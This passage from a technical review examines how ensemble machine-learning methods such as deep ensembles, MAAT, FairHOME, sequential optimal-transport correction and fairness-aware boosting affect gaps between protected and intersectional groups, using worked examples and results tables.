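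| Dataset | Single model | Ordinary ensemble | Ensemble of corrected members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions) | 51.3% | 57.0% | 67.7% |
| HAM10000 (skin cancer) | 65.7% | 69.8% | 71.1% |

In the tests, groups did not reach competence when the required true-positive rate was below 50%, and violations were small above that level. Ensembles of 3 members did about as well as ensembles of 21, within a wide margin of error. On the glaucoma data, an ordinary ensemble had a 6-point gap in true-positive rates by race. The method reduced the gap to less than 5 points and lost less than one point of accuracy. These results support using minimum rates, but each dataset had only one protected attribute, so they do not show whether the guarantee is practical for intersectional groups. Each of those groups would need enough sick people for tuning and testing.

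### Guarantees about discriminative risk

Bian (2023), in *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination*, asks whether the biases of combined classifiers cancel out in a vote, as their errors often do. The paper measures bias by discriminative risk, the share of people whose decision changes when only their recorded protected attributes change. If changing the recorded sex and race of 100 applicants changes a lender's decision for 5 of them, the discriminative risk is 5%. The measure can cover several attributes without dividing people into groups.

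The bounds depend on the voting margin, the difference between the vote shares of the winning decision and the runner-up. Suppose 15 of 21 members approve a loan and 6 reject it. At least five approvals have to become rejections to reverse the result, so a wide margin protects the decision against a few biased members. If a share η of people have a margin below some chosen value γ, then:

vote's risk ≤ (2/γ) × members' average risk + η

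For members with an average risk of 5%, a γ of 0.5 and an η of 10%, the limit is 30%. This is six times the members' own risk. Since 2/γ is at least 2, this bound can never prove that voting reduces the risk. A second bound can:

vote's risk ≤ (4/γ²) × joint risk + η

The joint risk is the probability that two members drawn at random would both change their decision about the same person. In a very large ensemble whose members each have a 5% risk and change their decisions independently, the joint risk is about 0.25%. If γ is 0.5, the limit is 4% plus η, so voting is certain to help only if fewer than 1% of people have a narrow margin. Bian therefore describes the cancellation of biases as less obvious than the cancellation of errors.

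A more basic limitation is that discriminative risk does not measure gaps between groups. A classifier that does not use sex or race as inputs has a discriminative risk of zero, but it can still select far fewer women if other features are proxies for sex. Bian acknowledges that zero risk is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. The bounds therefore help detect and limit direct use of protected attributes, for instance when choosing which members to keep, but they cannot guarantee that any gap in selection rates will shrink.

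### Ensembles that nobody designed for fairness

Most ensembles are built to improve accuracy. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (Gohar, Biswas and Rajan, 2022) tested 168 of them on four datasets, each with one protected attribute. The study took 121 of the ensembles from Kaggle, a website where people share models, and used standard scikit-learn models where Kaggle had too few. The seven types included random forests, which combine many decision trees, and boosting methods such as AdaBoost and XGBoost, which build trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of earlier ones. The table shows the smallest and largest median gaps in selection rates among the seven types.

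| Dataset | Attribute | Smallest gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (survival) | sex | 65 (XGBoost) | 81 (AdaBoost) |
| Adult (income) | sex | 17 (voting) | 20 (AdaBoost) |
| Bank Marketing (subscription) | age | 12 (voting) | 18 (random forest) |
| German Credit (credit risk) | sex | 7 (XGBoost) | 11 (AdaBoost, extra trees) |

The gap depends much more on the dataset than on the type of ensemble. Any accurate model of the Titanic data will have a large gap between women and men, since women were much more likely to survive.

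Gohar and colleagues attribute part of the difference between boosting methods to the size of their trees. In the Titanic data, sex is the most informative feature, so a tree only one or two splits deep relies heavily on it. By default, AdaBoost's trees are one split deep and XGBoost's are up to six. With trees of the same depth, AdaBoost was fairer than XGBoost on three of the four datasets. Adding more trees narrowed the gaps on the Titanic data but widened some of them on German Credit.

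The study also shows that the gap can depend heavily on the combination rule. One ensemble for the Adult data combined logistic regression, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour model and a single decision tree. Its gap was 7 points with majority voting and 14 with score averaging. The decision tree was less fair than the other members and gave almost everyone a score of 0 or 1, so it could outweigh them in an average. Switching from voting to averaging changed 558 of 9,049 decisions and raised accuracy from 81% to 83%. In another ensemble averaging was the fairer rule, so neither rule is always better.

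Gohar and colleagues examined an ensemble of nine models for German Credit with a gap of 20.3 points. Removing two members that were fair on their own narrowed the gap to 14.8 points. Testing the members separately was therefore a poor guide to the ensemble's fairness, as Dwork and Ilvento's results would suggest. The test data include only 300 people, so chance may explain part of the change.

### Ensembles of similar neural networks

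Gohar and colleagues compared ensembles with each other. Studies of deep ensembles compare an ensemble more directly with its members. A deep ensemble averages the scores of several neural networks, which usually have the same design and training data but start from different random settings.

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, reported that such ensembles become fairer without any correction. They combined 20 networks that recognise objects in photographs and measured accuracy on the ten kinds of object that a single network recognised best and the ten it recognised worst. On a dataset with 100 kinds of object, combining networks of one design raised accuracy from 92.4% to 93.5% on the best ten and from 50.7% to 58.3% on the worst ten. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst ten kept rising. Part of this gain may come from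 how the worst ten were chosen, because some were included when that particular network happened to do badly on them, and almost any other model would do better.

Only one of Ko and colleagues' tests involved a protected attribute rather than kinds of object. In that test, networks judged whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people in the data were men. The ensemble raised accuracy for the under-represented group from 9.4% to 21.8%, which means it still misclassified most of them. The paper describes this as accuracy for men, but a figure so low makes sense only for blond men.

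Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They trained 1,000 networks and compared ensembles of ten with their average member on 15 combinations of task and protected attribute. The data came from FairFace and UTKFace, two sets of face photographs that the networks classified by age, sex or race, and from CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. The ensembles performed better than their members on every task, but the gap in true-positive rates widened in nine of the 15 and narrowed in four. The table shows five of the results for faces, in percentage points.

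| Dataset | What the networks classify | Protected attribute | Change in accuracy | Change in selection-rate gap | Change in true-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | age | sex | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| FairFace | age | race | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| FairFace | sex | age | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| UTKFace | age | sex | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| UTKFace | race | age | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |

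These changes are small compared with the gaps that already existed. For age on UTKFace, for example, the average ensemble member had a 29.6-point gap in selection rates between the sexes. The ensembles widened gaps because one group gained more than the other. Accuracy rose for both groups in every task, and no group's true-positive rate fell significantly.

Schweighofer and colleagues explain the unequal gains by how much the members' predictions differ. If pₙ is the probability that member n gives to the correct answer, the diversity of the predictions for one person is:

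diversity = log(average of pₙ) − average of log(pₙ)

Diversity is zero if all members give the same probability, and 0.14 if two members give 0.9 and 0.3. Averaging can help a group more when its diversity is higher, and the researchers found that diversity differed greatly between groups in tasks where the ensemble changed the gaps.

One experiment tested this explanation on two artificial groups made from pictures of T-shirts and shirts. Each example in the disadvantaged group was a picture paired with random noise. In the advantaged group, a second picture of the same kind of garment gradually replaced the noise, so that different networks could learn from different pictures. When both groups had one picture and pure noise, combining the networks narrowed the gap in true-positive rates by 0.4 points. As the second picture became clearer, combining the networks widened the gap by 1.4, then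 3.7, and finally 5.5 points. This is good evidence that diversity among the networks can cause unequal gains, but it does not show that diversity explains all the unequal gains in real data.

Setting a separate threshold for each group often removed the added unfairness. In the age task on FairFace, it brought the gap by sex back to the level of the individual classifiers without reducing accuracy. But the thresholds did not always transfer to new data. In the race task on UTKFace, thresholds set on FairFace images to reduce the age gap in selection rates to 5 points instead raised it from 13.2 to 14.9 points. Rystrøm and colleagues also found that this method left a gap of more than 11 points on their glaucoma data.

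In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (2025), Claucich, Hooker and colleagues tested whether the gains Ko and colleagues found extend to protected groups. They combined up to 20 networks and compared accuracy for men and women. In one simulation, men made up 20% of the training data and 40% of the women's labels were wrong. The ensemble raised overall accuracy from 75.3% to 78.3% and reduced the gap from 1.9 points to almost zero. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for men, the group with lower accuracy, and by 0.7 points for women.

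The results for chest X-rays were less straightforward. A single network served women worse than men, but women gained more from combining networks. The gap closed with three networks, then reopened in women's favour as more were added. For both sets of images, the researchers also highlighted a ratio of men to women in the training data that gave small gaps. A developer who cannot choose the ratio may get less favourable results.

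### Why the findings differ

These studies largely agree that combining similar networks improves accuracy for every group. They differ mainly in which gap they measure. Ko et al. and Claucich et al. compared accuracy, while Schweighofer et al. compared selection rates, true-positive rates and false-positive rates. The hypothetical example below, in which half of each sex is qualified, shows how the same ensemble can narrow one gap and widen another.

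| Rate | Men, one model | Women, one model | Gap (points) | Men, ensemble | Women, ensemble | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 80% | 70% | 10 | 84% | 70% | 14 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 30% | 10 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 10 | 82% | 75% | 7 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 52% | 45% | 7 |

The ensemble corrects some wrongful rejections of men and some wrongful selections of women. Accuracy rises more for women, so the accuracy gap narrows, but fewer women receive the favourable outcome. Schweighofer and colleagues observed a similar pattern when the networks classified age on FairFace. The true-positive rate rose only for men, and the false-positive rate fell more for women.

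Classifiers also disagree more about some groups than others. Ko and colleagues found that two networks disagreed more often about the objects they recognised worst, which gave the ensemble more errors to correct there. Combining classifiers can therefore narrow the gap if this kind of disagreement is greater for the worse-served group, or widen it if the disagreement is greater for the better-served group, as in the experiment with shirts. Disagreement helps only when the combined answer tends to be right, so an ensemble cannot correct an error that most of its members share.

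The most relevant evidence on several protected attributes comes from Schweighofer and colleagues, who measured more than one attribute for the same ensembles. When the networks classified age, combining them widened the gaps by sex and by race on both FairFace and UTKFace. Combining similar networks therefore does not reliably narrow several gaps at once. None of these experiments measured gaps between intersectional groups such as non-white women, so a developer would have to calculate those groups' rates for the finished ensemble and compare them with the average member's.

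## Averaging predictions corrected for each attribute

Training similar networks does nothing to make their gaps between groups cancel, so a developer can instead train an ensemble's members for different purposes. *MAAT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains one model for accuracy and one for each protected attribute to reduce discrimination on that attribute, then averages their predictions.

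### How MAAT builds its models

MAAT works in three steps:

1. Train an accuracy model on the original data in the usual way.
2. For each protected attribute, remove training cases until both groups have the same share of favourable outcomes, and train a fairness model on the remaining cases.
3. For each new person, average the probabilities from all the models, and select the person if the average is at least 50%.

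All the models predict the same outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. The second step assumes that the outcome should be statistically independent of the protected attribute. In the Adult income data, for example, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income, but the fairness model for sex is trained on data in which the two shares are equal.

Chen and colleagues suspect that such differences come from an unrepresentative sample and from past decisions that wrongly favoured one group. They expect most of the wrong decisions to be favourable ones for the advantaged group or unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group, so MAAT removes cases only from these two categories. It also keeps the ratio between the group sizes the same.

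Suppose the data contain 800 people from the advantaged group, 320 of them with favourable outcomes, and 400 from the disadvantaged group, 80 of them with favourable outcomes. If MAAT removes a favourable cases from the first group and b unfavourable cases from the second, the two conditions are:

(320 − a) / (800 − a) = 80 / (400 − b)

(800 − a) / (400 − b) = 800 / 400

The second condition gives a = 2b. Substituting this into the first gives b = 80 and a = 160.

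| Group | Favourable | Unfavourable | Total | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, before | 320 | 480 | 800 | 40% |
| Disadvantaged, before | 80 | 320 | 400 | 20% |
| Advantaged, after | 160 | 480 | 640 | 25% |
| Disadvantaged, after | 80 | 240 | 320 | 25% |

MAAT removes a share of people from each group equal to the original gap, here 20%, so it discards little data when the gap is small. On the German Credit data, it removed only 34 of 1,000 cases.

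The new share of 25% is lower than the two groups' original combined share of 33%. When favourable outcomes are rare, this method brings the advantaged group most of the way down to the disadvantaged group's share. In the Adult data, both sexes would end up at about 14%, although about 25% of people in the data have a high income. The fairness model therefore tends to give everyone lower scores, and some of the reduction in the gap may come from selecting fewer people.

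### How averaging weakens each correction

With k protected attributes, MAAT averages k + 1 models, so the accuracy model has a weight of 1/(k + 1). That weight is a half with one attribute, a third with two and a sixth with five. Each fairness model has the same weight, so the correction for each attribute also weakens as the developer adds attributes.

A group's mean score in the ensemble is the average of its mean scores from the members, so the gap between two groups' means is also the average of the members' gaps. The table shows a hypothetical example in which each fairness model closes the gap on its own attribute and leaves the other gap unchanged. The gaps are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

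| Model | Gap in mean score by sex | Gap in mean score by race |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy model | 18 | 12 |
| Fairness model for sex | 0 | 12 |
| Fairness model for race | 18 | 0 |
| Average of all three | 12 | 8 |

Averaging reduces each gap by only a third. With five attributes, it would reduce each by a sixth. The reductions are larger if correcting for one attribute also narrows the gap on another, and smaller if it widens that gap. Gaps in selection rates can shrink by more or less than gaps in mean scores, because changes in selection rates depend on how many people averaging moves across the threshold.

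A developer can also choose unequal weights. Chen and colleagues tried 11 weightings, but only with one attribute at a time. They compared the results with Fairea, a baseline that replaces some of the original model's predictions with the most common outcome. Overall, equal weights beat this baseline most often, in 92.2% of cases, compared with 79.0% for the fairness model alone. But on the Adult data, the best weight for the accuracy model was 80% when correcting for sex and 60% when correcting for race.

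Averaging also narrowed gaps more often than the fairness model did alone (96.8% of cases against 81.0%), which is surprising because half of the average comes from the accuracy model, which is uncorrected. The fairness model may be overcorrecting. If 60% of men and 40% of women are qualified, a model that selects equal shares of both will usually have a higher true-positive rate for women, which can replace the original gap with one in the opposite direction. Averaging with the accuracy model would then bring the rates closer together.

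### Tests with two attributes

Chen and colleagues compared MAAT with Fair-SMOTE on sex and race together. They ran each method 50 times on each combination of two datasets and three types of model, which makes 300 cases per method. They scored the results for sex and race separately. MAAT beat the Fairea baseline in 96.5% of its cases, and Fair-SMOTE beat it in 50.2%.

| Dataset and attribute | MAAT | Fair-SMOTE |
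|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 99.6% | 23.4% |
| Adult, race | 93.9% | 1.7% |
| Compas, sex | 98.9% | 84.4% |
| Compas, race | 93.7% | 91.2% |

Most of MAAT's lead comes from the Adult data. On Compas, the two methods were almost equal for race. The test scored each attribute separately, so it could not detect a gap like classifier C's, which appears only between intersectional groups.

In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen and colleagues tested what the same 11 methods achieve when they correct two attributes together, as well as the side effects of correcting only one. They measured the worst-case gap between intersectional groups in 60 scenarios, each a combination of dataset, model type and measure. MAAT narrowed the average gap in 59 of them.

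The table shows the three most consistent methods, together with Fair-SMOTE and reject option classification. FairMask trains models to predict each person's protected attributes from their other features, then gives the classifier these predictions in place of the recorded values. The changes are relative to the original models, so −29.3% means the gap shrank by almost a third. F1 combines precision with the true-positive rate and is averaged here over favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

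| Method | Scenarios with a smaller gap | Significant and large reduction | Change in selection-rate gap | Change in true-positive gap | Change in F1, one attribute | Change in F1, two attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAAT | 98.3% | 71.7% | −29.3% | −29.2% | −1.0% | −2.9% |
| FairMask | 93.3% | 68.3% | −22.2% | −32.0% | +0.2% | −0.2% |
| Reweighting | 90.0% | 68.3% | −20.0% | −22.8% | −0.3% | +0.2% |
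| Fair-SMOTE | 56.7% | 38.3% | +15.2% | −14.9% | +1.8% | +1.5% |
| Reject option classification | 6.7% | 0.0% | +80.2% | +39.8% | +1.3% | +1.7% |

MAAT's advantage over FairMask and reweighting is modest, and it lowers F1 more. Its loss in F1 almost tripled with the second attribute, while the average loss across all 11 methods roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%. A larger loss is to be expected, since the accuracy model's share of the weight falls from a half to a third. Reweighting may be the better choice for a lender that cares about F1, as it narrowed the gap in 54 of the 60 scenarios without lowering F1.

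MAAT lost only 0.4% of its accuracy with two attributes, partly because just 17% to 24% of cases have the favourable outcome in four of the five datasets, so a model can select too few people and still be accurate. MAAT's average precision rose slightly while its average recall (the share of each outcome that the model identifies) fell by 3.0%, which would be consistent with selecting fewer people.

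MAAT beat the Fairea baseline in 81.2% of cases in this comparison, compared with 96.5% in the earlier test. The figures are not strictly comparable because the later study used more datasets and measured intersectional gaps, which are a more demanding test than separate gaps by sex and race. The four researchers who developed MAAT also ran the later comparison, so tests by other teams would be useful.

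MAAT, FairMask and reweighting all need the training data. Equalized odds post-processing was the most consistent of the methods that adjust only the finished predictions. It changes some decisions at random, with probabilities chosen for each group. It narrowed the intersectional gap in 85.0% of scenarios and lowered F1 by 2.1%.

### FairHOME: a vote over copies of one record

FairHOME, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Diversity Drives Fairness*, needs only one model and no further training. For each person, it makes copies of their record with every combination of protected attributes that occurs in the training data. The model makes a decision on each copy, and FairHOME returns the majority decision. If there is a tie, it returns the favourable outcome.

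Suppose a non-white woman applies for a loan and the lender's threshold is 0.5. Sex and race each take two values, so her record has four versions, all with her own income, debts and other features.

| Sex and race in the record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 0.58 | select |
| White woman | 0.53 | select |
| Non-white man | 0.52 | select |
| Non-white woman | 0.46 | reject |

The model alone would reject her, but FairHOME selects her by three votes to one. A white man with the same other features would get the same result, because his record would have the same four versions. If instead only the first version passed the threshold, FairHOME would reject everyone with these other features, including a white man whom the model alone would select.

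FairHOME's decisions depend only on the unprotected features, so its discriminative risk is zero. The method removes the direct effect of the recorded attributes but not the effect of proxies such as career length, because these stay the same in every copy of the input.

For the same reason, the default version of FairHOME changes nothing if the model does not take protected attributes as inputs. The versions of a record differ only in those attributes, so the model receives the same inputs each time. If it gives the applicant above a score of 0.46, all four versions get that score, and the vote is four to none against her. To benefit from the default version, a lender would have to include attributes such as sex and race in its model, and it would need to check whether the law allows that.

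Chen and colleagues tested FairHOME on 24 tasks, combining six datasets with four types of model. Compas had three protected attributes, and the other datasets had two. FairHOME reduced intersectional gaps by 47.5% on average across six measures: the worst-case gap and the average distance from the overall rate, each for SPD, EOD and AOD. FairMask came second with 37.9%, and MAAT reduced the gaps by about 32%. FairHOME's performance losses ranged from 0.1% for precision to 2.7% for the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the predictions match the outcomes, and F1 fell by 1.6%.

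Substantial gaps remain. The worst-case gap in selection rates fell from 19.5 to 11.6 points on average, but results varied widely between tasks. With logistic regression on the Adult data, the worst-case gap in true-positive rates fell from 32.2 to 6.8 points. With random forests on the credit default data, the gap in selection rates was almost unchanged, at 8.3 points before and 8.4 after. This variation is expected from a method that removes only the direct effect, because models differ in how much they rely on the recorded attributes.

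Another version of FairHOME also adjusts the other features in each copy, using linear regression to estimate how they vary with the protected attributes. This version could change the predictions of a model that doesn't take protected attributes as inputs. It cut the worst-case gap in selection rates by 61.3%, compared with 40.7% for the default, but it cut the gap in true-positive rates by less (41.2% against 47.8%) and beat the Fairea baseline less often. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise or excessive adjustments.

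In an experiment on Compas, FairHOME reduced the intersectional gaps by about 30% on average when it used only copies with one changed attribute. The reduction was 45.7% with only copies that changed two or three attributes, almost as much as the 47.3% with all the copies. The combination rule mattered much less, as voting, averaging and weighted averaging gave nearly the same results.

FairHOME significantly narrowed the gap between groups defined by a single attribute in 120 of 156 scenarios and significantly widened it in three.

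### Learning the weights

MAAT fixes its weights in advance. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, learn the weight from data instead. They combine an existing accurate model with a much simpler one:

combined score = α × accurate model's score + (1 − α) × simple model's score

The weight α is either the same for everyone or a function of each person's features. The method chooses it to minimise:

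average distance from the accurate model's scores + λ × largest gap in mean score between groups

A larger λ puts more emphasis on closing the gap. One version of the method trains the simple model separately and learns only the weight, while the other learns both together. The simple model uses as few unprotected features as possible, often only one in practice. That feature is years of education for the Adult data and the severity of the charge for Compas.

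Using a single weight for everyone limits how far averaging can close a gap. If the accurate model has a gap of 20 points in mean scores between two groups and the simple model has a gap of 4 points in the same direction, equal weights give a gap of 12 points, and no weighting can bring it below 4. The gap can close completely only if the simple model's gap runs in the opposite direction, just as a random mixture can close a gap only if its members' gaps cancel. Learning the two models together can produce such a simple model.

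Weights that vary between people are more flexible, because the method can rely more on the simple model for people whose features are common in one group. When Zhao and Ng plotted these weights, they saw differences between groups in some cases. The method does not need anyone's protected attributes to make a decision, but it can still respond to features related to them.

Zhao and Ng tested the framework on two attributes at once, sex and race, using the Adult and Compas data. On Adult, increasing λ clearly narrowed the gap in selection rates for most versions of the framework, with varying losses of accuracy. Neither the framework nor either of the two methods they compared it with was consistently best. On Compas, narrowing the gap for sex and race together reduced accuracy more than narrowing it for sex alone, and the framework outperformed the other methods less consistently. Gaps in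 true-positive and false-positive rates changed less predictably in both datasets because the penalty does not cover them.

These results support learning the balance between accuracy and fairness, but not any particular way of balancing several attributes. The framework combines only two models, so a single weight sets the correction for both sex and race. Zhao and Ng suggest adding more models with different fairness objectives in future work. One example would be a version of MAAT that learns a separate weight for each fairness model.

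### Correcting one attribute after another

Averaging weakens each correction because each model in the average corrects only one attribute. The alternative is to apply the corrections in sequence, each starting from the scores the previous one produced. *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2024) does this with optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to change one distribution into another with the least total movement.

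To correct a score s for one attribute, the method finds the person's rank within their own group g, looks up the score at the same rank in every group, and averages these scores by group size:

new score = Σ P(h) × Q_h( F_g(s) )

F_g(s) is the share of group g with a score of s or less, and Q_h gives the score at that rank in group h. Suppose half of the applicants are women, a woman with a score of 0.50 ranks above 70% of women, and a man with a score of 0.70 ranks above 70% of men. Both receive a new score of 0.60, the average of the two. Men and women then have the same distribution of scores, so any threshold selects equal shares of both. The method next corrects the new scores for race in the same way. The Python package *EquiPy* (2025) implements this kind of sequential correction.

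A developer can also partially correct for an attribute by averaging the new score with the old one. Unlike in MAAT, the developer can choose this balance separately for each attribute, and adding another attribute does not automatically weaken the existing corrections.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on census data for about 600,000 people in ten US states, predicting who earns more than $50,000. For sex and for race, they measured how far the scores of the group that differed most were from everyone's scores, then added the two results. The method reduced this sum from 0.354 to 0.009, while F1 fell from 0.753 to 0.730. An implementation of *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* reached the same F1 but left a sum of 0.207 and took about 33 times as long.

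The order of the corrections affects who benefits at each step. When the model predicted incomes, correcting only for race raised the predictions for women in the racial minority but lowered them for other women, who benefited only from the later correction for sex. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest partly correcting for sex while correcting for race, so that women's average prediction does not fall.

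They also claim that the order of the corrections makes no difference to the final scores, which would answer the objection that a second correction can undo the first. But the proof, in the preprint *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (2023), covers a procedure that corrects for sex separately among white and non-white people, while the formula they use in practice compares all men with all women.

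The difference matters when the attributes are correlated. The table shows a hypothetical example with 100 people, in which most men are white and most women are not. For simplicity, each correction shifts everyone in a group by the same amount.

| Group | People | Original mean score | After correcting for sex | After then correcting for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 40 | 70 | 62 | 58.8 |
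| White women | 10 | 60 | 68 | 64.8 |
| Non-white men | 10 | 60 | 52 | 55.2 |
| Non-white women | 40 | 50 | 58 | 61.2 |

The first correction gives men and women the same mean score of 60. The second closes the racial gap but raises the scores of non-white people, most of whom are women, so women end up 3.8 points ahead of men. Correcting for race first would close the gap between men and women but leave non-white people 3.8 points ahead. The problem disappears in this example if sex and race are independent. They are nearly independent in most census data, which may be why Hu and colleagues found such small remaining gaps.

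But independence does not protect intersectional groups. Suppose classifier C's scores follow one distribution for white men and non-white women, and a lower one for white women and non-white men. Men and women then have the same distribution overall, as do white and non-white people. Neither correction changes any score, so the 20-point gap between intersectional groups remains. Hu and colleagues' measure would be zero, since it adds up the differences on each attribute.

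The procedure in the proof would close this gap by giving men and women the same distribution of scores among white people, and likewise among non-white people. But it needs a reliable estimate of the score distribution in every intersectional group, which requires even more data than estimating a single selection rate. A lender with only 12 applicants in a group could not estimate their ranks precisely enough to correct their scores with confidence.

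## Letting an algorithm choose and weight the members

MAAT fixes its members' weights before anyone knows how the finished ensemble will treat each group. A developer can instead give an algorithm a score for accuracy and fairness, and let it search for the members or weights that improve the score. The search can run while the members are training, or afterwards on existing models. The algorithm optimizes only what the score measures, so a disparity between groups that the score leaves out can remain or widen.

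### Boosting with extra weight for some errors

AdaBoost trains one simple member per round, on cases that carry weights. The cases that this member misclassifies then gain weight, so the next member concentrates on them. If ε is the total weight of the misclassified cases, the member's vote in the ensemble has a weight of:

α = ½ ln( (1 − ε) / ε )

If ε is 20%, α is 0.69. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each misclassified case by e^α, which is 2 here, and the weight of each correctly classified case by e^(−α), which is 0.5. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

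Roy and colleagues adapted AdaBoost for several protected attributes in data where the outcome to be predicted is rare. In the Bank Marketing data, for example, only about one customer in ten subscribed, and among the subscribers, customers aged 26 to 59 outnumbered younger and older ones by 23 to 1. A classifier can close gaps between groups in such data by failing to detect the rare outcome in every group, and still be accurate overall.

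Their measure, Multi-Max Mistreatment (MMM), is the largest gap in true-positive or false-positive rates on any attribute:

MMM = maxₐ max( |TPR gap|ₐ , |FPR gap|ₐ )

Suppose the true-positive and false-positive gaps are 10 and 4 points by sex, and 6 and 12 points by race. MMM is 12 points. An older measure, disparate mistreatment, adds the two gaps for each attribute, giving 14 points by sex and 18 by race.

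The algorithm also multiplies the weight of each misclassified person by an extra factor:

c = maxₐ (1 + gapₐ)

The gap is the difference between the groups' true-positive rates for a qualified person, and between their false-positive rates for an unqualified person. An attribute counts only if the person belongs to the group with the worse rate. If no attribute counts, c is 1. The table shows a hypothetical round in which ε is 20%, women's true-positive rate is 20 points below men's, and non-white people's is 10 points below white people's.

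| Misclassified qualified applicant | Extra factor | Weight multiplied by (before rescaling) |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| White woman | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Non-white man | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Non-white woman | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Because the formula takes a maximum, the non-white woman gets no more weight than the white woman, although she belongs to both groups with lower rates. The algorithm can also miss intersectional gaps. If the true-positive rates follow the pattern of classifier C's selection rates, and each group has the same number of qualified people, everyone's extra factor is 1 and the algorithm does nothing to counteract the 20-point gap.

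The measure also treats every error as mistreatment, which does not suit decisions where some errors benefit the person. If a lender approves more unqualified men than unqualified women, the algorithm gives extra weight to those men, even though the error gave them a loan.

The gaps in the formula are computed from the votes of all the members trained so far, not from the latest member alone. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi introduced this approach in 2019 with AdaFair, a method for a single attribute. *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2022) extended it to more definitions of fairness. The gaps of individual members vary a lot between rounds, so a correction based on the whole ensemble changes more smoothly. The 2022 paper reports that this correction also gives better and more stable results.

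### Choosing when to stop

More rounds do not always improve the ensemble. Boosting keeps raising the weights of cases it cannot classify, including mislabelled and highly unusual ones, and the extra factor can make this worse. Roy and colleagues therefore train 500 members and then choose the round at which to end the ensemble.

After every round, the algorithm records three quantities for the ensemble so far: its overall error rate, its class imbalance (the difference between its error rates on qualified and unqualified people) and its MMM. It discards every round that is not on the Pareto front. For each remaining round, it calculates how far each quantity is from the worst value, as a share of the range between the worst and best values:

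rᵢ = (worstᵢ − oᵢ) / (worstᵢ − bestᵢ)

Dividing each r by the sum of all three gives the round's pseudo-weights, w, which show where its strengths lie. The algorithm selects the round with the lowest score:

score = Σ (1 − wᵢ) × oᵢ

The table applies this rule to three hypothetical rounds. Each is best on one quantity, so all three are on the Pareto front.

| Round | Error | Class imbalance | MMM | Pseudo-weights | Score |
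|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.27, 0.32, 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.00, 0.62, 0.38 | 0.33 |

The second round has the best score. The rule penalises one-sided rounds by giving the least weight to whatever a round does best. The first round has the lowest error, but its score gives that error no weight and counts its two poor results in full.

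A developer with other priorities can state how much each quantity matters, and the algorithm picks the round whose pseudo-weights are closest to those preferences. A developer who cared only about accuracy would get the first round here. In the experiments, however, giving all the quantities equal importance produced worse trade-offs than the default rule.

### Results of the boosting method

Roy and colleagues compared their method with six others on four datasets, each with two or three protected attributes, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table shows each method's accuracy, then the share of cases with the rarer outcome that it recognised in the worst-served protected group.

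| Method | Adult | Bank Marketing | Credit default | Compas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFair (corrects one attribute) | 84%, 63% | 88%, 62% | 81%, 33% | 65%, 50% |
| Reductions approach | 83%, 54% | 88%, 21% | 79%, 21% | 65%, 55% |
| MiniMax (targets the worst-off group) | 86%, 49% | 90%, 45% | 82%, 37% | 68%, 49% |
| MI-Fair (penalises mutual information) | 84%, 65% | 89%, 69% | 80%, 59% | 68%, 60% |
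| New method, all 500 rounds | 69%, 64% | 36%, 28% | 71%, 68% | 64%, 63% |
| New method, chosen round | 81%, 79% | 81%, 72% | 74%, 65% | 66%, 63% |

With the chosen round, the new method had the lowest MMM of these published methods on Adult (5 points), Compas (4) and credit default (1). The reductions approach had a lower MMM on Bank Marketing, but it recognised only 21% of subscribers in the worst-served group, which is the problem Roy and colleagues set out to avoid.

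The choice of round greatly affects accuracy. On Bank Marketing, using all 500 rounds gave an accuracy of 36%, while the chosen round gave 81%. This is still below the 90% that a classifier would get by predicting that nobody subscribes, so the method mislabels many non-subscribers in order to recognise more subscribers.

Whether this helps the worst-served group depends on the outcome being predicted. In the Adult data, recognising more people with high incomes would help them if the prediction decided who got a loan. In the credit data, the rarer outcome is default, so a higher figure means that the classifier identifies more of a group's defaulters, which helps the lender but not the defaulters.

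AdaFair corrected only one attribute in each dataset, and its MMM was high on Bank Marketing and Compas. It did better on Adult and credit default, which Roy and colleagues attribute to a strong correlation between the protected attributes. Their evidence is a statistical test with a p-value near zero, but even a weak correlation gives such a value in a dataset of 45,000 people. They do not report how strong the correlation is, and Chen and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.10, between sex and race in the Adult data.

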